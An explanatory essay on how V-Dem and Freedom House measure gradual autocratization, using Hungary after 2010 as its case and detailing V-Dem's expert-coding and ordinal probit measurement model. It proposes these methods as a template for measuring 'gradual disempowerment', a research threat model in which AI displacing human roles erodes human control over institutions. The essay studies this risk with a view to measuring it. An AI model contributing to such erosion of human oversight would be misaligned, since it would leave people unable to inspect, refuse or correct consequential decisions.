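# Democracy Indices and the Measurement of Gradual Autocratization as a Template for Disempowerment Metrics

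## How democracy, or human control, can be lost without a decisive event

A democracy index rates how democratic a country is, usually once a year. The best known come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and Freedom House, based in Washington. V-Dem puts fixed questions to thousands of country specialists and combines their answers statistically. Freedom House has analysts score political rights and civil liberties, and it sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Researchers now rely heavily on these indices to track *autocratization*, meaning any substantial and sustained move away from democracy. Much recent autocratization has come in small legal steps under elected governments. Some AI researchers have described a similarly incremental loss, in which people's influence over the economy, culture and the state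 shrinks as AI takes over the roles that gave them that influence. They call this *gradual disempowerment* and would like to measure it too.

### Dahl's account of electoral democracy

V-Dem, like much of political science, takes its idea of electoral democracy from the American political theorist Robert Dahl. In *Polyarchy* (1971), Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal in which the government keeps responding to the preferences of its citizens and treats them as political equals. This requires that citizens can form preferences, express them to each other and to the government, and have the government weigh them equally. No large state fully manages this, so Dahl called the real systems that approximate it "polyarchies".

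Dahl listed eight institutional guarantees that a polyarchy depends on: freedom to form and join organisations, freedom of expression, the right to vote, eligibility for public office, the right of politicians to compete for support, alternative sources of information, free and fair elections, and institutions that make policy depend on votes. He arranged regimes along two dimensions: how much public opposition they permit and how many people may take part. Late eighteenth-century Britain had lively opposition but a tiny electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but gave voters no choice.

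On this account, democracy comes in degrees and has no single part whose removal ends it. A country can hold every election on schedule while its citizens lose the independent news and organised opposition that made the vote informative. The rules on paper (*de jure*) and the practice (*de facto*) can then diverge widely.

### From coups to executive aggrandizement

Democracies used to end on a known date, through a coup or an executive coup. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally try to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, the elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo (2016) showed in *On Democratic Backsliding* that both have become rarer. She counted five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

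Bermeo calls what has taken their place *executive aggrandizement*. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one, without a change of leadership. A legislature or referendum approves each measure, or a freely elected official lawfully decrees it. Bermeo considers this legal process the defining feature because it lets the leader present every change as the voters' mandate. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the body that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

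Aggrandizement is one form of *democratic backsliding*, which is autocratization that begins in a democracy. Bermeo explains why aggrandizement is hard to resist, and the same reasons make it hard to measure. Established democracies change their election and media laws all the time, so a change proves nothing by itself, and bad intent is hard to show. The institutions under attack may have been sheltering corrupt politicians. Gradual backsliding also lacks what she calls the "bright spark" that brings people out to protest. Even so, she preferred the new pattern to the old one, because partial erosion leaves in place some institutions that can correct the others.

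### Hungary after 2010

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele 2018) treats Hungary as the archetype. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote, which the existing electoral law turned into 68 percent of the seats in a single-chamber parliament. That was enough to amend the constitution, which took a single two-thirds vote. *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (Scheppele 2013) describes how the post-1989 system paired this easy amendment rule with a very powerful Constitutional Court. The court was the only serious check, so a party that held two thirds of the seats and also controlled the court would meet no other obstacle.

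Parliament began with the court. It changed the rules so that the governing party could select judges with its own votes alone, enlarged the bench from 11 to 15, and cut the court's jurisdiction in some areas. A new constitution, in force from January 2012, ended the court's power to review almost any law in the abstract, but let individuals bring complaints that the state had violated their rights. This would bring many more cases, which would require more judges. As *Autocratic Legalism* recounts, critics could not tell whether parliament was packing the court or giving it the resources it needed. When the judges ruled against the government, parliament amended the constitution to nullify the ruling or took away more of the court's jurisdiction.

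The government then turned to the ordinary courts. It lowered the judges' retirement age, ostensibly to modernise the profession. Since the most senior judges held the leadership posts, this opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The head of a new judicial office and the public prosecutor gained the power to move any case to any court, which party leaders said would reduce backlogs. When the European Court of Justice found the retirement rule unlawful, Hungary complied by reinstating the judges, but not in their old leadership positions.

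Fidesz also "strengthened" the ombudsman, the audit office, the media board and the election commission, with long terms of office and appointment by supermajority. Constitutional designers recommend both measures to protect independence, but Fidesz itself held the supermajority, so the measures protected its own appointees against later governments. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012) found that after only two years the government had very few checks on itself and had placed loyalists in long-term posts with a veto over its successors.

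Observers could count the effect of only one step, the electoral law. OSCE/ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014* (2014), the final report of Europe's main election-monitoring body, describes a parliament cut from 386 seats to 199, with 106 single-member constituencies and 93 seats from national lists. The old law credited votes for losing constituency candidates to their party's national list, and the new law also credited the winner's surplus votes. If a candidate won by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's party still added 15,000 votes to its list total, but the winner's party now added 4,999.

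That change alone gave the governing alliance six extra seats. It finished with 133 of 199, the minimum for the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the constitution. Without the six seats, it would still have won the election comfortably but would have fallen short of that majority.

Fidesz did not need a censor to get favorable media coverage. OSCE/ODIHR found many outlets and formal diversity, but also that businesspeople linked to Fidesz were buying up media companies and that the state was steering its advertising to certain outlets. Three of the five television stations it monitored covered the Fidesz campaign almost entirely in a positive tone, while more than half of their coverage of the opposition alliance was negative.

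The Center for Fundamental Rights, a Hungarian think tank of young lawyers and law students, answered the monitors' criticisms point by point, according to XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014). The center argued that parliament had passed the election laws well before the vote and that the new system favoured "the more popular force" rather than any particular party. It added that the ruling parties would have won 61 percent of the seats under the old rules. That would still have been a majority, which counts against the charge that Fidesz stole the election, but it is short of two thirds. The monitors also credited the government with real improvements, including simpler candidate registration and a legal requirement for more equal constituencies. Anyone scoring the reforms law by law would have had to count some of them as gains.

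### Why a checklist misses it

Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", a state stitched together from parts that are each normal in some democracy. "No one part is objectionable", she wrote in 2013, so an inspector with a checklist of elections, parliament and courts will tick every box.

Her example of the budget council shows how such rules combine. The council, which Fidesz filled with loyalists, could veto any budget that added to the debt, and the law set no deadline for the veto. The constitution required parliament to pass a budget by 31 March. If it failed, the president could dissolve parliament and call new elections. Plenty of countries have a fiscal watchdog, a budget deadline or a rule for dissolving a deadlocked parliament. Together, the three would have allowed Fidesz appointees to bring down an opposition government in its first year. A reviewer who assessed each rule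 separately and added up the results would miss this combined effect.

The borrowing was often literal. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* traces Hungary's unequal constituency sizes to German standards and its compensation for winners to Italy. Germany can tolerate unequal districts because half of its parliament comes from party lists, and the allocation of those seats restores proportionality. Hungary adopted the German tolerance for unequal districts without the seat allocation that corrects for it.

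A weakness of this argument is that every country's constitution is a mixture, so a critic free to condemn combinations can condemn any of them. Scheppele guards against this by looking at direction over time, specifically whether a leader mounts a sustained attack on the bodies meant to check that leader. The test is sensible, but it requires judging motive and practice, and reading statutes isn't enough for that.

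At least one existing rating picked up Hungary's democratic decline early. In the same newsletter as Scheppele's 2013 essay, the political scientist Grigore Pop-Eleches pointed out that Freedom House still classed Hungary as Free, slightly ahead of Romania. But Freedom House's separate press-freedom survey had already recorded a fall of 13 points on a 100-point scale, the largest two-year drop of any country in the 2011 edition. Freedom House did not take Hungary off its list of consolidated democracies until 2015, and Orbán stayed in office until he lost the 2026 election. The checklist criticism therefore applies more to yes-or-no questions about formal institutions than to graded questions about how those institutions behave.

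### Disempowerment without a takeover

Most writing about catastrophic AI risk has described something like a coup, in which one capable system, or several acting together, seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any such event.

They begin by asking why large social systems serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they put more weight on these systems' dependence on people. Economies have needed workers, whose wages also make them customers that firms must please. When the paper appeared, labour's share of national output in the United States had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of output. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gave even autocrats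 a reason to educate their subjects and avoid provoking them. It also left people in the chain of command who could refuse an order. Ideas have needed people to hold them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. People rarely notice the influence this dependence gives them because they have never lived without it.

When AI does the work more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people to do it, and ordinary competition is enough to bring this about. A firm that insists on human review of every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. A government that keeps people in its military planning may fear a rival that has stopped doing so. Each adopter has a good reason of its own, and each AI system may do exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues state that the process requires no scheme or power grab by AI systems.

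They also expect the obvious remedies to move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a state taxes AI profits to pay its unemployed citizens an income, those citizens come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

All this is a forecast based on incentives, and nobody has observed the full process. The best historical support is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and tends to be less accountable to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. But this case involves only one system, in countries that still needed human officials and soldiers, so we can't infer from it whether the economy, the culture and the state would all stop needing people together, or what would happen if they did. Under the forecast, the early stages would also look pleasant, with fast growth and efficient public services, so the usual statistics could improve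 while human influence fell.

For that reason they call for metrics of human influence in the economy, culture and politics. They acknowledge that this is hard because, for many of these systems, "we lack external reference points" for judging how well the systems serve people. Their open questions include where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

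### The measurement problem

Someone who wants to track either loss faces the same difficulty, and it has four parts.

Democracy is a matter of degree, since Dahl's guarantees can hold more or less fully. So is *human control*, which here means people's practical ability to inspect, refuse, correct and replace the systems that make consequential decisions. An official in a benefits office might at first read every recommendation an AI system produces, then one in twenty, then only the weekly totals. Control would fall a great deal over that time, with no natural place to draw a line between having it and having lost it.

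No agreed event marks the end of a democracy that erodes gradually. Two scholars who both think Hungary stopped being a democracy could date the change to 2010, when one party gained the power to change the constitution, to 2012, when the new constitution took effect, or to the 2014 election. Any date depends on the rule chosen to define the end of democracy.

Gradual autocratization happens through many small steps. Hungary's parliament passed more than 400 laws in under three years, and most of them, on their own, would change a national democracy score by no more than its margin of uncertainty. The steps' effects also interact, as in the budget trap, so even if each step were measured perfectly, the sum would not equal the total effect.

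Finally, informed people disagree about whether a given step is a loss at all. Counting the judges on Hungary's Constitutional Court more carefully would not have settled whether adding four seats helped the court or captured it. Similarly, a tax authority that hands its audits to an AI system may have freed its staff to hear appeals, or it may have removed the people who could have refused an improper instruction. In Hungary, observers could at least see that Fidesz gained from nearly every change, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, need not benefit anyone in this way.

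## What the experts are asked, and who they are

V-Dem deals with this kind of disagreement by asking its experts narrower questions. Someone who scores Hungary judges, for example, how independent the Constitutional Court is and how hard the government tries to censor the press. They do not have to decide whether enlarging the court was good or bad for democracy. V-Dem calculates the overall result from their answers.

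### From an idea to a question

V-Dem's measurement starts from seven principles that, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), people have in mind when they speak of democracy. The electoral principle is that rulers answer to citizens through periodic elections. The liberal principle is that individuals and minorities need protection from the state and from the majority, which requires, among other things, that someone can restrain the executive. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines these two principles in a score from 0 to 1.

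One part of the LDI measures how far the legislature and other watchdogs constrain the executive. V-Dem builds it from four *indicators*, each the score for one specific question. They cover whether the legislature questions officials, whether it would investigate the executive, whether opposition parties can use these powers against the majority's wishes, and whether bodies outside the legislature oversee the executive. The full dataset has 531 indicators.

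*Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording of each question. "Legislature investigates in practice" asks experts how likely it is that a legislative chamber or committee would investigate and reach "a decision or report that is unfavorable to the executive" if the executive were engaged in "unconstitutional, illegal, or unethical activity". Experts answer on a five-point scale from 0 ("extremely unlikely") to 4 (certain or almost certain), where 2 means even odds.

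If V-Dem counted actual investigations, a parliament that had opened none in ten years would score zero, whether the government was clean or the parliament was too frightened to act. A hypothetical question that assumes wrongdoing isolates the strength of the check. But nobody can look up the answer, so an expert has to infer it from past scandals, from who controls the committees, and from what happened to the last legislator who tried to investigate.

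A companion question on executive oversight applies the same premise to other bodies, "such as a comptroller general, general prosecutor, or ombudsman". It suits Hungary after 2010 very well, because the audit office and the ombudsman looked protected on paper, and V-Dem's experts have to consider whether Fidesz appointees would publish a report against the party.

But the oversight question has an ambiguous middle answer, "Very uncertain". An expert who knows the country well and thinks the odds are even could pick it, and so could one who has no idea. In the 2025 edition, V-Dem's statistical model also did not readily produce stable estimates for this question and some others.

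### Facts that researchers can look up

V-Dem's own researchers code some items without country experts. For the legal right to vote, they consult constitutions, election handbooks and country histories, and record the percentage of adult citizens who have that right in national elections. They record universal suffrage as 100 percent and universal male suffrage as 50 percent. V-Dem calls such items factual and the expert-scored ones evaluative. The 2025 codebook has 231 factual variables and 256 evaluative ones, excluding add-on surveys.

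Even the factual items need some judgment. Where a nineteenth-century law gave the vote only to men who owned property or could read, researchers estimate the percentage of people who could vote from wealth or literacy statistics, according to Coppedge and colleagues. If the records are very poor, the researchers draw on conditions in similar countries or colonies.

A bigger problem is that the legal suffrage share can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how democratic a country is. It can stay at 100 percent after a coup that suspends elections, because V-Dem changes it only when a new constitution or law changes who may vote. V-Dem therefore keeps a second suffrage figure that drops to zero when the electoral regime is interrupted, but even this would not distinguish a democracy from the Soviet Union, which also held regular elections with universal suffrage.

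For this reason, where V-Dem has both *de jure* and *de facto* indicators, it bases its indices mainly on the *de facto* ones. Coppedge and colleagues explain that they want to portray the "real situation on the ground". In its instructions to experts, V-Dem marks the difference with the phrases "by law" and "in practice", and warns that one person may have to judge the practice while V-Dem takes the legal position from another source. This partly answers Scheppele's objection to checklists, since a court that is independent only on paper gets no credit for its formal independence. But it also means that outsiders cannot verify the most important numbers against a document.

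Much therefore depends on how well the questions are written. Specialists in each field, such as courts, parties or the media, began drafting them in 2009, and the team spent two years revising them. In 2011 V-Dem piloted the questions in twelve countries. From each of six regions it chose one country it expected to be easy to score and one it expected to be hard. In the Americas these were Mexico and Suriname. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Organization and Management*, report that almost 100 experts submitted 461,000 ratings. The team then dropped or rewrote the weakest questions and concluded that it needed more experts per question.

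### Questions that wait for an election

Experts can answer most questions for any year, but V-Dem asks about the conduct of a national election only for years in which one took place. These election questions cover matters such as the accuracy of the voter registry, vote buying, intimidation by the government, violence, and whether the losers accepted the result. Experts score standing arrangements, such as the rules on disclosing campaign donations, every year.

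Between elections, V-Dem carries the last election's scores forward. This affected the United States' scores in 2025. The country's LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57, by far its largest one-year drop since 1789, and both of the executive-constraint questions described above were among the indicators that fell most. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), which covers free elections and the freedoms they need, fell only from 0.84 to 0.74. However, all its election-specific indicators were still based on the 2024 vote, and V-Dem noted that this limits how far the EDI can drop in a year without an election.

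Carrying scores forward is reasonable, because there is no voting fraud to assess in years without an election. But it delays the recording of changes when a government prepares its advantage early. Hungary's parliament rewrote the electoral law well before the 2014 election, but experts could not score a parliamentary election under the new law until that vote took place. Until then, only answers to the yearly questions could show a change.

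### Who answers

V-Dem's *expert coders* are country specialists who score the evaluative questions by choosing among the described categories. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts their number at over 4,200, while Coppedge and colleagues count more than 5,000 recruited over the life of the project. About 85 percent are academics, and the rest are mostly people such as senior journalists, editors and judges. Three quarters have doctorates. Only about 30 percent are women, which V-Dem regrets and attributes to inequalities in university careers.

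V-Dem divides the questions into about fifteen surveys by theme, and few people know a country well enough to answer more than two to four of them. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and often recruits seven or more, because some never finish. For the March 2026 edition, it recruited an average of 5.1 experts for each survey in each country. Over the years, it has used about 38 experts per country.

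In the first years, regional managers and their assistants drew up 100 to 200 names per country. V-Dem now relies on recommendations and, between 2019 and 2025, often advertised openly as well. The project's lead researchers choose among the candidates by five criteria:

- expertise in the survey's subject, usually shown by an advanced degree, publications or a relevant career
- connection to the country, with at least three of every five coders being nationals or permanent residents
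- willingness to do a long and demanding job carefully
- impartiality
- a mix of professional backgrounds among the coders of one country

V-Dem uses the residence rule to prevent a Western or Northern bias, but relaxes it where local experts would be in danger or too dependent on the regime. Across the project, about two thirds of the coders are nationals or residents of the country they score.

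Impartiality is harder to ensure. V-Dem rejects anyone with close ties, past or present, to a party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank. In a polarized country, this might exclude most of the well-informed people on both sides. When V-Dem cannot find neutral experts, it sensibly tries to recruit experts with a range of political views, though this is not the same as having neutral ones.

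V-Dem keeps the coders' names secret and will neither confirm nor deny that a given person took part. A government that dislikes its score could punish coders, and a country that is safe today may not be safe in ten years. Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to pressure coders in advance. But it prevents critics outside the project from checking whether a country's coders are impartial.

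Each expert completes an online survey alone and gives each rating a confidence level from 1 to 100. Returning coders see their earlier scores and may revise them, which helps them stay consistent but may also make them reluctant to change them. V-Dem pays a small fee, which Coppedge and colleagues consider too low to attract anyone for the money. They add that recruitment has been difficult in the richest countries as well as the poorest.

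The target of five matters because, as Coppedge and colleagues found, when few coders remain, a score can shift significantly just because one leaves, even if nothing in the country has really changed. They strongly advise against using any estimate based on three or fewer ratings, and V-Dem publishes the number of ratings behind each score so that users can filter those estimates out.

### Which experts are reliable

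After coding, every expert fills in a questionnaire about their age, sex, education, employment and ideas about democracy. Here V-Dem does ask for an overall judgment, by having experts rate from 0 to 100 how democratic their own country and several prominent others are. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether personal factors like these predict how experts rate a country. Only origin did so consistently, with experts from the country itself judging it more harshly than foreigners do.

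That result does not show which group is right. Local experts may know of abuses that foreigners miss, or they may hold their own government to a higher standard. Either way, if a country's local experts went into exile and foreigners replaced them, its raw ratings could rise even if its politics had not improved. V-Dem's statistical model tries to correct for differences in how strictly coders rate.

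A harsh coder can still be reliable, because ratings that are always one step too low are easier to correct than ratings that vary erratically. In *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019), several of whom work on V-Dem's measurement, studied reliability separately from harshness. For six randomly chosen V-Dem questions, they estimated each coder's reliability from the pattern of ratings and checked how it related to the coder's characteristics and behaviour. Most characteristics, including gender, made little consistent difference. Experts who were attentive, confident in their ratings and knowledgeable about the context tended to be more reliable.

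This is useful for recruitment and offers some reassurance that the shortage of women has not made the ratings less reliable. But nobody has a true score for parliamentary oversight to compare the answers with, so a coder counts as reliable when their ratings follow the same pattern as everyone else's. If only one of five experts knew that the governing party had suppressed an audit, that expert would look unreliable.

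### How Freedom House scores a country

Freedom House uses a different procedure for its annual survey, *Freedom in the World*, which has ten questions on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties. Each question is worth 0 to 4 points, so the maximum is 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, or 100 in all. An additional question, on whether a government is deliberately changing a territory's ethnic composition, can only subtract points. The totals determine the country's status category.

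Because Freedom House asks so few questions, each has to cover a lot. It has no separate question on whether the legislature would investigate the executive. The nearest equivalents are questions about whether safeguards against official corruption are strong and effective, and whether the judiciary is independent. Freedom House lists narrower questions under each one as guidance, but the analyst gives a single score for the whole. Like V-Dem, Freedom House gives more weight to practice than to law.

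Freedom House staff and outside analysts draft a report on each country, using news coverage, academic work, reports by non-governmental organisations and their own contacts, and propose scores. They then defend the scores at review meetings organised by region, where staff and a panel of expert advisers compare countries and question the reasoning. The final scores represent the consensus of analysts, advisers and staff.

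Analysts start from the previous year's score and normally change it only if an event that year justifies it, such as a crackdown on the press or a first free election. Under the methodology, they also occasionally record gradual changes without such an event.

### Separate answers or a shared one

A review meeting lets people pool what they know. The analyst who has heard about the buried audit can tell the others, and a colleague who covers the neighbouring country can object that the same conduct earned a lower score there. V-Dem's coders have no such exchange, but this also means that a senior or persuasive colleague cannot talk them out of their view. One eccentric answer also has limited influence on the result.

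Settling on a score in a meeting conceals disagreement. If five specialists all give one country a 2 on a question, while for another country two say 1, one says 2 and two say 3, a meeting could reasonably settle on 2 for both. V-Dem's central estimates for the two countries might also be close, but the margin of error would normally be wider where the experts disagree. V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) includes a file of the individual ratings and reliability scores for 273 indicators, so readers can examine the disagreement themselves.

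Agreement among V-Dem's coders can mislead too. They answer separately, but they may rely on the same newspapers, conferences and international reports. If all five take a mistaken impression from the same source, V-Dem will report it with a narrow margin of error. Adding a sixth coder who relies on that source would narrow the margin further without correcting the mistake.

V-Dem also does not require experts to justify their ratings, though they may write comments, so a government that objects to a score has no stated facts to dispute. Freedom House publishes a narrative with its scores, so a critic can point out which claims are wrong.

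Freedom House's practice of starting from last year's score is probably the more serious drawback for measuring slow decline. Suppose a judiciary loses a little independence every year through early retirements, transfers and new appointment rules. An analyst who begins with a 3 may find nothing in any single year that justifies a 2, so the score could stay at 3 long after the courts have changed. V-Dem's coders also choose from a few whole numbers, but they do not all lower their ratings in the same year, so the combined estimate can fall gradually.

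Freedom House is better placed than V-Dem to notice separate rules that work together, such as Hungary's budget trap, because its analysts consider a country's elections, courts, legislature and media side by side. V-Dem divides those subjects among different surveys, which mostly different people answer. An expert on the legislature might see the trap and give the legislature a lower score for it, but V-Dem has no question where the expert could report the trap itself.

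## Turning disagreeing answers into an estimate with a margin of error

For each question, country and year, V-Dem has about five whole-number answers, and they often differ. Many expert surveys publish the average. V-Dem instead uses a *measurement model*, a statistical model that turns several coders' answers into one estimate with a margin of error.

### How far off an average of five can be

In V-Dem's files of individual ratings, coders' answers for the same question, country and year usually have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from their average) of 20 to 25 percent of the scale. That is 0.8 to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4.

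If the coders err independently, the standard error of their average is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of coders. With five coders, it is between 9 and 11 percent of the scale, or 0.36 to 0.45 points. A 95 percent margin is about twice as large, so if the average is 2.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.3. Halving the margin would take twenty coders per question.

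Changes are easier to measure than levels if the same people answer both times. Suppose five coders answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 one year and, in the same order, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 the next. Their average falls from 2.8 to 2.2. If five different people had given the second set of answers, the fall of 0.6 would have a standard error of 0.53 and could easily be chance. Because the same people answered, the standard error can be calculated from each coder's own change. Three went down a point and two gave the same answer, so the standard error is only 0.24. This gain in precision depends on each coder applying the same standards in both years.

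A plain average also gives careless and careful coders the same weight, and it assumes that they all mean the same thing by each answer. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'"

### The model step by step

The main example is a question about freedom from political killings, meaning killings of political opponents by the state or its agents without due process. Coders answer on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means that such killings are systematic and that top leaders typically approve them, a 1 that they are frequent, a 2 that they are occasional, a 3 that there are a few isolated cases, and a 4 that there are none. States often hide these killings, so coders have to judge from incomplete evidence.

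The model assumes that each country has a true level of freedom from political killings in a given year, which lies on a continuous scale and can't be observed directly. Each coder forms an impression of that level, which may be too high or too low, and converts it into one of the five answers using personal cut-points between them. A coder with high cut-points is strict, because a country has to do better to earn the same answer.

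For one coder and one country in one year, the probability of answer k is:

Pr(answer = k) = Φ((τₖ₊₁ − z) / σ) − Φ((τₖ − z) / σ)

- **k** is the answer, in this case 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.
- **z** is the true value for that country and year, on a scale centred near zero.
- **τₖ** (tau) is the cut-point above which this coder gives answer k rather than a lower one. There are four real cut-points. To complete the formula, τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ is plus infinity.
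- **σ** (sigma) is the size of this coder's typical error.
- **Φ** (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

The formula gives the chance that the coder's impression lands between the cut-point for answer k and the next one up. Statisticians call this an ordinal probit model. Pemstein and colleagues also write it with β = 1/σ, which measures how closely a coder's answers follow the truth. When β is near zero, the answers are almost pure noise.

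The approach comes from educational testing, where a pupil's ability is the hidden value and the exam answers are the evidence. V-Dem fits the model separately to each of more than 200 questions.

### A strict coder and a lenient one

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the police in a country kill two opposition organisers in a year without orders from above, and the true value is 0.5. Two coders know the same facts and have the same typical error, 0.5, but one is stricter.

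| Coder | Cut-points for answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Chance of answering 2 | Chance of answering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −1.2, −0.2, 0.8, 1.8 | 0.645 | 0.270 |
| Lenient | −1.8, −0.8, 0.2, 1.2 | 0.270 | 0.645 |

For the strict coder, the chance of a 2 is Φ((0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5) − Φ((−0.2 − 0.5) / 0.5) = Φ(0.6) − Φ(−1.4) = 0.726 − 0.081 = 0.645. The strict coder will most likely call the killings "occasional" and answer 2, while the lenient coder will most likely call them "isolated" and answer 3.

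V-Dem has to work backward from the answers to the true value. The strict coder's score of 2 indicates a value between −0.2 and 0.8, and the lenient coder's score of 3 indicates one between 0.2 and 1.2. Values from 0.2 to 0.8 fit both answers, so the different scores do not reflect a disagreement about the country. The best fit is 0.5.

In the same way, two coders can disagree and still give the same answer. If both had answered 3, the strict coder's answer would have implied a value between 0.8 and 1.8, and the best fit would have been 1.0.

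The correction matters most when the coders change. If a second lenient coder replaces the strict one and also answers 3, the plain average rises by half a category, from 2.5 to 3, although nothing in the country has changed. The model's best fit rises by only a fifth of a category, from 0.5 to 0.7.

The model also gives more weight to reliable coders. With normally distributed errors, the right weight is 1/σ², so a coder whose typical error is half as large counts four times as much. An expert who alone knows about a suppressed audit looks unreliable and so loses weight. The loss depends on how often the expert disagrees with colleagues, because the model estimates one σ for each coder from all of that coder's answers to a question. It is large if the expert disagrees regularly, but small if the expert has agreed for decades and disagrees only about a single year.

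Since a value like 0.5 means little to most readers, V-Dem also converts its estimates back to the question's original scale. It calculates how likely a typical coder would be to give each answer, then averages the answers using those probabilities as weights. Suppose a typical coder had cut-points of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a typical error of 1. If the true value were 0.5, the coder would give the answers 0 to 4 with probabilities of 0.02, 0.14, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, and the converted score would be 2.48. Pemstein and colleagues warn that this conversion distorts distances, so a step from 1.0 to 1.5 may not equal one from 1.5 to 2.0. A steady decline could therefore appear to speed up or slow down on a graph of the converted scores.

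### How the model estimates strictness

V-Dem doesn't know the coders' cut-points in advance, so its software estimates them together with the true values and the typical errors, by finding combinations that would make the actual answers likely. Most of the original coders rated the same country for every year from 1900 to 2012, so their answers can be compared over many years. A coder who keeps answering 2 where a colleague answers 3, and 1 where the colleague answers 2, is probably stricter. If a coder's answers move up and down without any relation to the others', that coder's typical error is probably large.

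The method is Bayesian: it starts from stated assumptions, called priors, and revises them using the data. One prior is that coders of the same country have similar cut-points and that the average cut-points of different countries are also fairly close. The model therefore requires a lot of evidence to attribute a large gap in ratings to differences in strictness. Another prior is that no coder uses the scale in reverse.

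Many northern European countries have had top marks from every coder for decades. If the model counted each year as a separate judgment, these coders would seem extraordinarily reliable. But V-Dem's survey form lets a coder drag one answer across many years, so fifty identical answers may represent a single decision. The model therefore treats any stretch in which no coder changes an answer as one observation. Pemstein and colleagues think this probably makes the margins of error too wide, but they prefer that to making them too narrow.

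They also tried a version of the model that assumed each year resembles the one before. It gave Germany scores that were much too high for the years of the Holocaust. Every coder had put those years in the lowest category, but the good post-war years pulled the estimates up. They dropped the assumption, so the present model lets a country's score fall as abruptly as its coders' answers do.

### Bridge coders and anchoring vignettes

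Comparing coders of the same country cannot reveal whether they are stricter than coders of another country. Suppose all five coders of one country are lenient and all five of another are strict. The coders agree within each country, so their answers don't show that the two groups use different standards.

V-Dem's first remedy is *bridge coders*, country experts who also score at least one other country over a long period. If a bridge coder rates the second country lower than its own experts do, V-Dem can use its model to infer that the bridge coder is stricter. Since the bridge coder has also rated the first country, the comparison links the two countries' experts. Coppedge and colleagues count between 600 and 700 bridge coders, who score 2.5 countries on average. V-Dem used to encourage them to pick countries with very different histories, which showed how they used the whole scale. It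 now steers them towards countries that have few bridge coders.

Another 350 experts have scored several countries for a single date, usually in 2012. Some rated those countries so differently from the regular coders that the countries' scores jumped for that year. V-Dem now uses these ratings to estimate strictness but not to score the countries.

Bridge coding assumes that coders apply the same standards abroad as at home. V-Dem has found that local experts judge their country more harshly than foreigners do, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. If bridge coders are strict at home and generous abroad, the model's comparison of the two groups of experts will be wrong. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that a coder may use different cut-points for different countries and are considering ways to allow for this.

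Few people know a second country well enough to score it, so V-Dem also uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented cases that contain all the facts a coder needs but no country name or date. For the killings question, a vignette might describe a country where the police shot two activists during the year and the government then prosecuted the officers. Every coder reads the same facts, so if one answers 2 and another 3, they probably have different cut-points. V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near the boundary between two answers, where strict and lenient coders are most likely to disagree.

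V-Dem introduced 116 vignettes covering 31 questions in its 2015–16 update, and has since extended them to essentially every question that experts answer. Any coder can volunteer to score vignettes, and those who do receive them for a random selection of their questions, typically a fifth. Some vignettes fail because coders cannot agree even on which of two invented countries is better. In 2018, V-Dem replaced the worst-performing vignettes, about 20 percent of the total.

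This still leaves too few links between countries. *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* (Pemstein, Tzelgov and Wang, 2015) attributes the problem to how few coders rate more than one country. V-Dem compensates with another prior. For each country and year, the model starts from the coders' average rating, weighted by their stated confidence, and moves away from it as the evidence requires.

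Estimates of political killings in the Netherlands illustrate why this helps. When Pemstein and colleagues started every country from the world average, the Dutch estimate for 2013–14 fell, although this was the only period in which every coder gave the country a perfect score. When they started from the coders' average, the estimate for that period was the best in Dutch history. However, where links to other countries are scarce, the estimate stays close to the plain average, and any difference in strictness between countries' coders stays in the score. Pemstein and colleagues say they cannot rule out comparability problems between countries.

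Other expert surveys suggest that the size of this problem depends on the subject. *Anchoring the Experts* used vignettes to check a 2010 survey on the positions of political parties and found little difference between countries in how experts placed them. *Comparative Research Is Harder Than We Thought* examined a survey on the integrity of elections and found that none of its eleven dimensions was comparable across regions. V-Dem's subject is much closer to the second survey's, so its model should be more reliable on whether Hungary became less democratic between 2010 and 2014 than on whether it was more democratic than Romania in either year.

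### Whether the model beats a plain average

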